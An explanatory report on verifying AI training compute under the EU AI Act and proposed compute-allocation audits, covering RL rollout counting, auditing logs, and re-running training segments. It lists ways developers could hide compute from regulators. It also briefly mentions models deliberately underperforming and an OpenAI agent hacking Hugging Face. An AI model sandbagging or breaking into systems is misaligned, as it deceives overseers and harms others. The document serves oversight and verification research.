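According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its legal "provider" only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and adds 2 × 10^24 operations of RL. The combined total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the company added only 22% of the original compute, so it would not become the provider. Cursor's Composer 1.5 would exceed the one-third mark, since its RL reportedly took more compute than the pretraining of its base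 model.

### A model that crosses the threshold because of its rollouts

In this example, a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. In the RL stage, the model generates another 12 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the developer trains on a quarter of them. Under the earlier formulas, each token generated takes two operations per parameter and each token trained on takes six, so the total builds up as follows.

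| Stage | Tokens | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Learning from rollouts | 3 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating the rollouts used for learning | 3 trillion | 0.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating the discarded rollouts | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^25 |

The model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold only if the discarded rollouts count. The Commission's rule counts them, so the developer must notify the Commission. Under the narrower definition, which excludes them, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

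The guidelines also allow an error margin of 30% of the reported figure. For this model, an estimate as low as 8.8 × 10^24 would be within the margin and would not lead to a notification. The Commission allows the margin for real uncertainty, for example when a developer estimates compute before training ends, and expects the developer to document its assumptions. A developer that knows its total may not subtract 30%, but an outsider would struggle to prove that it knew.

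RL also affects when the duty to notify begins. According to the part of the Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate compute in advance. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest an initial notification when the developer commits its chips, shortly before pretraining. In the example, the model stays below the threshold during pretraining and crosses it about two-thirds of the way through RL. A developer that had planned the whole RL stage would know early that the model would cross the threshold, but one that kept extending RL because the model was still improving might find out only a few days before.

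### Comparing the developer's two estimates

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute from either the hardware or the model. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates. They compared the two for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

The study proposes combining the two estimates into one figure, but its main text uses the geometric mean and its annex uses the harmonic mean. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below it. A regulator would have to choose between the two means before using the method.

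The tolerance matters much more. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 operations, and the AI Office compares this with an accurate estimate made by the other method.

| Largest gap the AI Office accepts | Largest true total that would pass |
|---|---|
| 30%, the Commission's error margin | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Twofold, the range of honest disagreement | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Tenfold, the Joint Research Centre study's sign of a breach | 9 × 10^25 |

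With a tenfold tolerance, a developer could use nine times the threshold compute without notifying anyone, so it is useful only for catching gross errors. The regulator should also ask about gaps between twofold and tenfold. Erben and colleagues suggest that it request the figures behind each estimate, including the chips, hours, utilisation, parameters and tokens.

The gap between declared compute and a hardware total can also be wider for honest developers that do a lot of RL, because the hardware total may include evaluations and failed experiments, which the Commission's rules exclude. Khatri and colleagues' largest run took at most a quarter of the chip-hours in their whole study, so a hardware estimate for the project would be about four times too high for that one model. A developer hiding part of a run could claim that the missing operations were experiments, and the AI Office could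 test that claim only with a breakdown of the individual jobs.

### Comparing the declaration with provider records and energy use

A cloud provider's records make it harder for a developer to lie about the number of chips and hours, but the developer could still lie about utilisation. Suppose the records confirm that a developer rented 9,000 chips for 58 days, or 12.5 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed at most 4.5 × 10^25 operations.

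If the developer achieved 60% utilisation, the true total is 2.7 × 10^25 operations. By claiming 20%, the bottom of the normal range for training language models, it could declare 9 × 10^24. The declaration would be consistent with the bill but leave out two-thirds of the operations. The Commission counts operations in all number formats equally, so if the developer had also used 8-bit numbers and claimed 16-bit ones, the true total could be 5.4 × 10^25, six times the declared figure.

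Describing the job as reinforcement learning (RL) would make a claim of low utilisation more believable. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of only 5% to 20% for RL, and the same bill implies fewer than 10^25 operations anywhere in that range. The AI Office would need chip readings, which some providers collect, to check the utilisation.

Energy use gives another check on chip-hours. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the rental would use about 17.5 gigawatt-hours. A developer that declared only 4.2 million chip-hours, enough for 9 × 10^24 operations at 60% utilisation, would have to explain why the electricity use was about three times what those chip-hours would need. A developer that reported the chip-hours correctly but lied about utilisation would be harder to catch, because power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations.

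The energy figure is only useful if it comes from a meter. Developers may report an estimate, and if they calculate it from their declared chip-hours, it can't be used to check those chip-hours. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies' environmental reports could supply energy data, but the data would have to be detailed enough to isolate the training run.

### Records outside Europe

The Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based (see the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But under Article 91, the AI Office can obtain records only from the developer, not from the cloud company. It could ask a Californian developer for its cloud invoices, but it could not use Article 91 to ask the cloud company whether they were genuine.

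Erben and colleagues consider checks through cloud providers technically feasible but legally difficult. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with other governments, especially the United States. They suggest instead encouraging developers to ask their providers for usage data as proof of compliance. Providers would have no legal duty to supply it.

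Such a voluntary scheme could work well for a developer that wants to clear its name. The AI Office could compare the provider's statement with the declaration and ask about any difference. But a developer with something to hide would not ask for the data, and its refusal would be suspicious only if most other developers had agreed. A statement from the developer's own parent company or a close partner would also be less credible.

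The Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market. The Commission expects developers to notify it during training if they intend to release the model in the EU, but a developer that trains a model only for internal research might never have to declare it, however large the run. This limits the Act's value for verifying an agreement to slow AI development, since a company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

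### Looking for undeclared runs

If a developer exceeds the threshold and does not report it, the AI Office has no declared estimate to check. Erben and colleagues discuss several ways to find such developers, but most of these methods would need new laws or help from other countries.

KYC checks could give the AI Office a list of large cloud customers, and the Office could then look for any that had released a model in the EU without notifying it. This would narrow the search, but many of the customers would have used the chips they rented for something other than training a model.

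Regulators could also map large clusters and their owners, using company announcements, compulsory reports, chip sales and satellite images. A map that included only clusters above the American order's cut-off of 10^20 operations a second would miss some that can reach the EU threshold. The 5,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which could complete a run of 10^25 operations in 58 days, has only a twentieth of that computing power. Erben and colleagues see monitoring without the owner's cooperation as a last resort, best reserved for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

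A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests, without access to the hardware. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as pretraining compute rises, and that these errors help predict its test scores. If a model did much better than its declared compute total suggested, the regulator could question the developer.

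This check has become less reliable as training methods have improved. The formulas Erben and colleagues describe are based on pretraining, but Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, owes part of its high scores to a small RL stage. An unexpectedly high score may therefore come from good RL rather than hidden compute. Developers can also make a model underperform on purpose.

Employees may know things these methods would miss, such as whether a developer omitted discarded rollouts from its total. The Act extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of its rules. Erben and colleagues want employees of developers and cloud companies to have safe ways to report, and leave open whether the existing protections are enough. Reports from cloud company employees would be especially valuable because the AI Office has no direct power under Article 91 to demand those companies'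 records.

Even if the AI Office cannot prove how much compute went into a powerful model, Article 52 allows the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The developer would then have the same safety duties as if it had declared more than 10^25 operations.

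## Auditing an AI company's own compute logs

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer declares a single compute total for each model. The developer's internal records can be far more detailed and can cover the chips it owns as well as those it rents. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), in which AI companies would use such records to publish regular breakdowns of their compute, and independent auditors would verify the breakdowns.

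Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any agreement to slow AI development would need something like verified disclosures of how companies use their compute, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule. He gives the auditor two tasks: confirming that the chips the auditor knows about did the work the company claims, and confirming that the company has no others.

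### From job log to published breakdown

Larsen and Dean set out the scheme in four steps. They published it quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

First, the company logs every job's chip-hours, chip type and time, along with other details that depend on the type of job.

| Type of job | User | Model | Data | Transcript | "Feeds into training?" | Links to other jobs |
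|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner of the job | – | Code and datasets | – | – | Jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
| External inference | Customer's access key or login | Yes | Tokens | Yes, unless the contract forbids keeping it | Yes | – |
| Internal inference | Access key | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with the same exception | Yes | R&D jobs it launched |
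| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with the same exception | – | Jobs it monitors |

A sample entry in the proposal records an employee's training program, `train.py`, running on a dataset called web-mix-v9 for 96,000 chip-hours on GB200 chips.

In the second step, the company sorts the jobs into capabilities work, which makes its AI more capable, and everything else. It also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. To add up hours from different chips, it converts them into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an H100.

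The ratio used to convert between chip types can change the result. Suppose a company uses 100,000 older chips for research and 100,000 newer ones to serve customers. Research takes 33% of the company's compute if each newer chip counts as two older ones, but 40% if it counts as one and a half. A company might be able to defend either ratio, because a chip's advantage depends on the job. Generating text depends heavily on memory speed, while training depends more on arithmetic. Larsen and Dean would require companies to publish their ratios.

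The third step is a public disclosure, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean give two hypothetical breakdowns as examples.

| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
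| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer service that feeds back into training counts as capabilities work, so capabilities work uses 66% of compute in the first case and 20% in the second.

Readers would need the company's total compute as well as the percentages. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* describes growth so fast that a company could cut capabilities from 66% of its compute budget to 20% the next year and still spend more on them than before.

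Each disclosure would also explain the method, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error rate. It would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capabilities really went to capabilities work, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 projects was mislabelled. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45% for one disclosure and 97% over six disclosures, which would span about three months. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description of it.

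Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the breakdown where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a specific legal duty. They expect this to encourage internal checks, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure the figures were right.

The fourth step is verification by a third-party auditor.

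### How the log treats reinforcement learning

An RL run would appear in the log as at least two kinds of job. The learning job would be classified as R&D, and its entry would list the code and datasets. The rollouts would be classified as internal inference, and their entries would list the model that generated them and whether they feed into training. An auditor could trace the link in either direction, because the R&D entry would also list the jobs that the learning job started.

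In the earlier example, an RL run uses 70 million chip-hours and learns from one rollout in four. Learning takes about 11 million chip-hours and generation about 59 million. If the company marked only the rollouts it learned from, the "Feeds into training?" field would cover about 15 million chip-hours of generation. But Larsen and Dean count generating and filtering data as capabilities work, so all 59 million should go in that category. Clear instructions for the field would need to say that discarded rollouts count, as the European Commission's counting rules do.

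A developer can fill in this field because its training software has to track which rollouts to load and how each one scored. An outside provider may see data moving from the generating machines to the learning machines or into storage, but evaluation results and backups move the same way. If the data is encrypted, the provider can't tell rollouts from evaluation results or backups.

A company might save its coding agents' work in November and decide in January to train on it. It could update the old log entries, but it would already have published its compute breakdown for November, so it would have to either correct that breakdown or count the compute when the work entered training.

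The public breakdown has no separate line for RL. It includes rollouts for capabilities work in the 64% for capabilities R&D, along with pretraining and experiments. An auditor with the log could calculate an RL figure by adding the compute for rollouts marked as feeding into training to the compute for the learning jobs that used them.

### What counts as capabilities work

Larsen and Dean define capabilities work as anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Most reinforcement learning would count. For example, a run that taught a coding agent to report failed tests honestly would probably also make it a better programmer.

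Research is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project had itself warned in August that a regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows much more about its own work and most projects mix the two. Under a cap on capabilities compute, the company would also have a strong incentive to label borderline projects as safety work.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition with two aims. Restrictions on capabilities activities should slow AI progress even when companies relabel their work, and experts should agree on how to classify most cases. Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet both aims, but it would leave no compute for safety research or for giving the public access to models. They therefore allow exceptions,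 but they would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss a harmful one, and they pay little attention to activities that use little compute. If disputes became unmanageable, they would consider dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

The AI Futures Project instead proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would fund all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors, so an auditor would mainly have to check that it had published everything. However, researchers might avoid using the company's best code, which would make their safety work less relevant. The group would start with 5% of compute and raise the share to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked. Publication could settle many arguments about safety research, but it wouldn't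 help an auditor confirm that the far larger share of compute labelled "serving customers" had been used for that purpose.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor could compare the log with several other records, each of which would test a different part of the company's claim.

| Comparison | What a match would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| List of chips with purchase and rental contracts | The company has listed the chips in those contracts | Chips used through another company or under a missing contract |
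| Logged chip-hours with cloud bills | The log accounts for the hours the company rented | What the chips were doing |
| Logged activity with power readings | Chips listed as idle were probably idle | The type of job |
| Sampled log entries with code, data and outputs | The labels on those jobs are right | Jobs missing from the log |
| Log and disclosure with staff interviews | Employees know of no unlogged work or pressure to relabel jobs | Exact amounts, and secrets that few people know |

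A company with 500,000 identical chips has 168 million chip-hours available over two weeks. If it reports 7% as idle, the log should account for the other 156 million. The idle 7% is equivalent to 35,000 chips, enough for about 7 × 10^25 operations of pretraining in 58 days on the earlier assumptions. An auditor therefore can't just assume that chip-hours missing from the log were idle.

Power readings are useful because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. This estimate assumes, as before, that a busy chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, and that an idle one draws a quarter of that. If all 35,000 chips were secretly working, they would draw an extra 37 megawatts, which is less than 6% of the company's total. Ordinary differences between jobs could hide a change of that size, so the auditor would need separate readings for the racks the company listed as idle.

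The bills and contracts are mostly private. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's October IPO filing did not state how much it pays each cloud provider, and that the company had not yet filed its compute contracts. So an outsider can't reconcile Anthropic's compute with its spending. Anthropic earns over 40% of its revenue from customers who buy access to its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For those sales, an auditor might need the cloud companies' records to confirm that the users were real customers.

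An auditor has to sample both the company's log and the activity of its chips. Sampling log entries lets the auditor check their labels but doesn't reveal jobs that the company never logged. To find those, the auditor could choose chips and times at random, use chip or power readings to check whether each chip was busy, and ask for the log entry for each busy one. If 2% of all chip-hours were busy but unlogged, 150 random choices would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Re-running a logged job would be a stronger test than reading its code.

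Interviews could uncover work missing from the records. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers, backed by legal protection and harsh penalties for the company, might be enough to verify a simple compute split. That seems optimistic for small violations, since employees may know that a project exists without knowing how many chips it uses. A large RL run is harder to keep secret, because many engineers must build its tasks and keep it running.

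### How believable is a 6% error?

Larsen and Dean consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a real slowdown, because limits on compute would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is a judgement about a system that nobody has built, and there appears to be no published trial in which auditors tried to find work a company had deliberately hidden in its logs.

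One way to test the estimate is to see how easily small mistakes would add up to it. The table uses the illustrative slowdown breakdown and treats the 6% as a share of the company's total compute.

| Undetected problem | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Chips missing from the inventory, equal to 1.5% of the total | 1.5% |
| 15% of the "idle" compute was in use | 1.1% |
| 5% of the compute for "serving customers" went to capabilities work | 2.6% |
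| 10% of "non-capabilities R&D" was capabilities work | 1.1% |
| Total | About 6% |

The auditor would have to be 85% to 98.5% accurate in every category. That looks achievable with full access, but hard if many customers' contracts prevented the auditor from reading transcripts. Honest mistakes would partly cancel out, but a company trying to exceed a cap would benefit from errors in all four categories.

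An error of this size would matter more under a tighter cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. A company could report 15% but use 21%, 40% more compute than the cap allows. The disclosure would still show a large drop from the 66% in the example without a slowdown.

It would be much less useful for ruling out an individual training run. For the company with 500,000 chips, 6% is 30,000 chips. In 58 days, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations of pretraining, or about 2.3 × 10^25 of RL at the 15% average utilisation used earlier. Both are well above a threshold of 10^25.

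Larsen and Dean worry most about two loopholes, using other companies' compute and mislabelling capabilities work. They recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company is doing neither. Leicht (2026) argues more broadly in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they seem "fairly easy to game". Auditing answers part of this objection, but auditors can't trace work moved to an outside company unless that company opens its records too.

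### A real claim: Anthropic's pretraining delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by "at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

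An auditor would first have to confirm that Anthropic had planned to start in November. Chip reservations, budgets and launch schedules from before the decision could show this. Without them, the auditor couldn't rule out that January was the original date. Reservations that a cloud provider had also recorded would be better evidence than internal documents that Anthropic could have rewritten.

The auditor would then check the job log from November until the January start for any large job using the new model's pretraining code and data. Smaller research runs continue during the delay, so the auditor and Anthropic would need to agree on how to tell a trial from the start of the main run. When pretraining begins, the first saved copy of the weights should be untrained. If it already predicted text well, some training would have happened earlier. No auditor could confirm the full delay in early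 December, because it had not yet ended.

Cloud bills would add little evidence, since Anthropic would normally pay for reserved chips regardless of what it ran on them. The public breakdown that Larsen and Dean propose might not show the delay either. If Anthropic moved the chips from pretraining to RL, only the detailed log would show the change, because both uses would count as capabilities R&D and the public percentage would stay the same.

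Amodei's statement concerns the pretraining of one new model, so Anthropic could keep its word and still use the chips for RL that makes its existing models more capable. Epoch AI lists reasoning training and synthetic data among the methods that can now use significant compute and improve a model without more pretraining. An auditor could measure how much RL took place by adding up the rollouts from existing models that fed into training, then comparing the total with that of the months before the delay. An increase would not contradict Amodei, but it would mean the delay slowed development less.

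Lifland makes a related criticism of delays that apply only to training runs. Researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company can use them all at once when training resumes, which he calls a "software overhang". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a model-based estimate that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can reduce Anthropic's lead without slowing the whole field much.

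Amodei also announced a voluntary 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The log would be a good way to check this promise, because each entry for internal inference names the model and links to any research jobs it launched. Some researchers, including Evan Hubinger, think such waits are a better way to slow development than compute caps. In reply to Hubinger, elifland and romeo (2026) argue in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that caps are about as good or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best.

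### Who could do the auditing

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has the access closest to what an auditor would need. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

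METR's staff could probably question the people running Anthropic's training and examine at least some job records. Checking the chip inventory would require more access, because ordinary employees usually can't open supplier contracts and invoices. Redactions can also be substantial. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Redactions might affect a finding about the pretraining delay less, since METR could publish a yes or no without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

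OpenAI described a different arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay. They could verify a compute breakdown only if OpenAI included its job logs in one of those scopes, and a long delay would defeat the purpose of a disclosure every two weeks.

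Both companies chose to admit these evaluators. From 2028, a law called SB 315 will require annual audits in Illinois, the first compulsory ones in any US state, according to Morrison Foerster. An annual audit could examine a year's worth of two-week disclosures together, but a false disclosure might stand for months before then. The audits would be most useful for checking compute claims if they covered the job log as well as the company's safety procedures. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

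Another California bill comes closer to what Larsen and Dean propose. SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier R&D from April 2027 and require them to publish their compute allocations. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but consider its verification too weak and slow. Independent checks of the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit until then. The bill would also let each developer choose how to measure its operations. A developer with many types of chips could choose the method and assign its chips to jobs to get the lowest R&D share.

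### Secrecy, cost and independence

A company's job log contains some of its most valuable secrets, including its training code, datasets and plans. It may also identify customers and contain their conversations. Competitors could use even the public percentages to infer how heavily the company was investing in new models.

The scheme limits exposure by giving the detailed records only to the auditor. The AI Futures Project suggests having AI systems examine the most sensitive material, since their operator can delete their memory afterwards. This could keep secrets from human auditors, but somebody would have to choose the AI system, and neither the audited company's model nor a competitor's would be obviously neutral.

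Companies could begin disclosing some information without an audit. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish the figures immediately. A total for each finished model would help outsiders judge compute thresholds, but it would leave out experiments, abandoned runs and internal use of AI, which the two-week breakdown would include.

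Auditing may also be expensive. According to Stan, METR used $400,000 worth of AI tokens in one investigation of the incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. But an investigation of that size every two weeks would cost about $10 million a year, a tiny amount compared with Anthropic's quarterly compute spending of nearly $10 billion. Skilled staff may be harder to find than money, since someone has to understand the training code well enough to notice a false label.

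Funding is a more serious problem. METR investigated OpenAI's agent using credits that OpenAI paid for. Companies normally pay their financial auditors too, but an AI auditor that depends on the developer for money, computing power and access has several reasons to avoid a dispute. A government could reduce this dependence by collecting a fee from all large developers and assigning the auditors itself.

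In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko raises the concern that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The concern applies less to counting chip-hours than to testing whether a model is dangerous, because a chip-hour means the same thing for every generation of models. It applies more to classifying what the chip-hours were used for, because developers keep changing how they combine generation, scoring and learning. An auditor using last year's description of an RL run could put this year's rollouts in the wrong category.

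## Re-running samples of logged work

An auditor can repeat part of a logged job to test whether the company's chips ran the listed code on the listed data, which reading the code and data can't prove. If the log records that 100 updates on certain data turned one set of weights into another, an auditor who has the starting weights and the data can repeat the updates and compare the result with the logged final weights.

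### Shavit's scheme

Shavit proposed in 2023 to combine this test with records made by the chips themselves. The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software (firmware) briefly pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. It also calculates a hash of the copy, a short number that changes if anything in the copy changes. The developer keeps the copy, and the chip or a trusted server keeps the hash.
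2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run: the settings, the data in the order used, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints.
3. The verifier selects chips at random from a register of owners, inspects them for tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them.
4. The verifier selects random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks that the result is close to the recorded one.

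Because the copies are taken at random times, a developer can't load fake weights just before one. Each copy contains only one chip's share of the model, but that share is millions or billions of numbers that would be very hard to produce without doing the real training. The hash therefore ties the transcript to a particular chip at a particular time, which an ordinary job log cannot do.

Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so the earlier run on 50,000 chips for 58 days would leave about 290,000 snapshots, of which the verifier needs to find only one. For a company with 100,000 H100 chips, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run above a threshold of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. For a threshold of 1.3 × 10^26, 60 inspections would be enough, because a larger run occupies more of the chips. The 90% chance applies only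 to runs of at least twice the threshold, since a snapshot from the first half of a run doesn't show that the run exceeded the threshold.

Covering ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year at the 10^25 threshold. Shavit estimates that this would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

### How many segments to check

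The same logic applies to the transcript. If a share f of its segments is false and the verifier checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run, but the compute each check takes depends on the length of the segment. The table assumes a run of 235,000 updates with a checkpoint every ten, which gives 23,500 segments.

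| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the run repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 299 | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13% |

For a run of 10^26 operations, repeating 1.3% would take about 900,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. Shorter segments reduce this computation but need more storage. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model at 810 gigabytes, so 23,500 copies would fill 19 petabytes. With a checkpoint every 100 updates, storage would fall to 1.9 petabytes, but 299 checks would repeat 13% of the run.

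The formula assumes that a false segment always fails the test. A dishonest developer would try to make as few segments fail as possible, for example by joining the records of two genuine runs and presenting them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, and 300 checks would have about a 1% chance of hitting it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends countering this by running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

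A developer might also invent data to make it look as if training that never happened had produced the weights. Researchers have already fooled the original version of the re-running test this way. Known defences include starting from provably random weights, training on the data in an order the developer did not choose, and checking that each checkpoint has partly memorised the most recent training data. Baker and colleagues caution that experiments on these defences are limited and that new attacks may appear. Shavit sees one advantage for the verifier, which can keep some tests secret until the developer has handed over the transcript.

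### Why honest repeats differ

Two honest repetitions of the same training can give slightly different weights, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Chips usually add at higher precision, but the effect remains. Thousands of processors may finish their parts in a different order each time, which can change the order of the additions. The differences grow as training continues.

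A verifier can allow for rounding differences by accepting any result within a set distance of the recorded one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies such a tolerance to fine-tuning and inference. Its method divides the work into blocks and repeats selected ones inside a protected area of a processor, using hashes to detect changes to the stored data. Each block depends only on the recorded values at its edges, so a verifier can check many blocks at once. However, a cheat can exploit any tolerance by keeping false results within the accepted distance.

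The alternative is to make the developer's software add numbers in a fixed order, so that every repetition matches exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this increased running time by 1.6% to 8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. They found a much larger slowdown for one common way of dividing a model's layers among chips, where the fixed-order settings cut the speed of data exchange by 64% to 89%. They propose new software to avoid this slowdown. For inference, Baker and colleagues expect exact repetition to add little overhead.

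### Checking without seeing the weights

To repeat any training, the verifier needs the developer's secret weights and data. Shavit therefore proposes checking the work on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no outside connection that both sides have examined. The developer would initially give the verifier only hashes of its transcript, then load the actual files inside the cluster. Only the result of the check would leave the cluster.

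Rival states may not be able to agree on a chip both trust. In MIRI's design, each side supplies hardware it trusts. Both sets of machines repeat the work, and the two sides compare results before releasing anything.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the verifier's need for such access. They let a developer prove cryptographically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. But these proofs have been slow and expensive to produce. One of the fastest earlier systems needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Earlier systems also proved a simplified version of the calculation, which rounded numbers differently from the calculation the chips had performed.

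Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would avoid most of the work of proving an entire training run by proving only samples of it. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of its starting weights, data and model design. During training, its software would hash intermediate results at every step, while devices on the network hashed the traffic between machines. When an auditor chose a step, the developer would repeat it on its own chips and prove that randomly selected values were correct and matched the published hashes.

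They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, not counting the cost of producing the proofs. Nobody has measured this at full scale, and they extrapolated the largest part of the estimate from the test on eight chips. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months (mid-2029) and list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover RL, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3.

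Proofs of inference are closer to practical use than proofs of training because they involve no weight updates. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a developer commit to one model and then prove that this model wrote a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They would prove which model produced a text, but not what anyone did with the text afterwards.

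### Work missing from the log

Re-running samples measures how long the declared work takes, which helps to show whether the logged jobs account for nearly all the chips' time, though it can't reveal jobs missing from the log. If a developer logs 100 chip-hours for a job and re-running it takes 80 on the same kind of chip, the other 20 need explaining. Baker and colleagues warn that developers could hide work by padding their programs with unnecessary calculations or by claiming to have run the same job more often than they did.

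Chips could also keep the log themselves. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced each result. A counter inside the chip would reveal whether the developer had deleted any certificates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related design that puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. This processor would count operations, record hashes of the training data and help prove that certain work did not happen.

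These features need to withstand attacks by a developer that has the chips in its own building. Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones would, since researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections. Intel counted 55 newly discovered weaknesses in its own and AMD's products of this kind in 2024. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

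Separate devices are easier to add to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a network tap for two of the tasks described here: confirming declared jobs and showing that the cluster ran no others. It does not cover which jobs should be allowed.

### Six layers of checks

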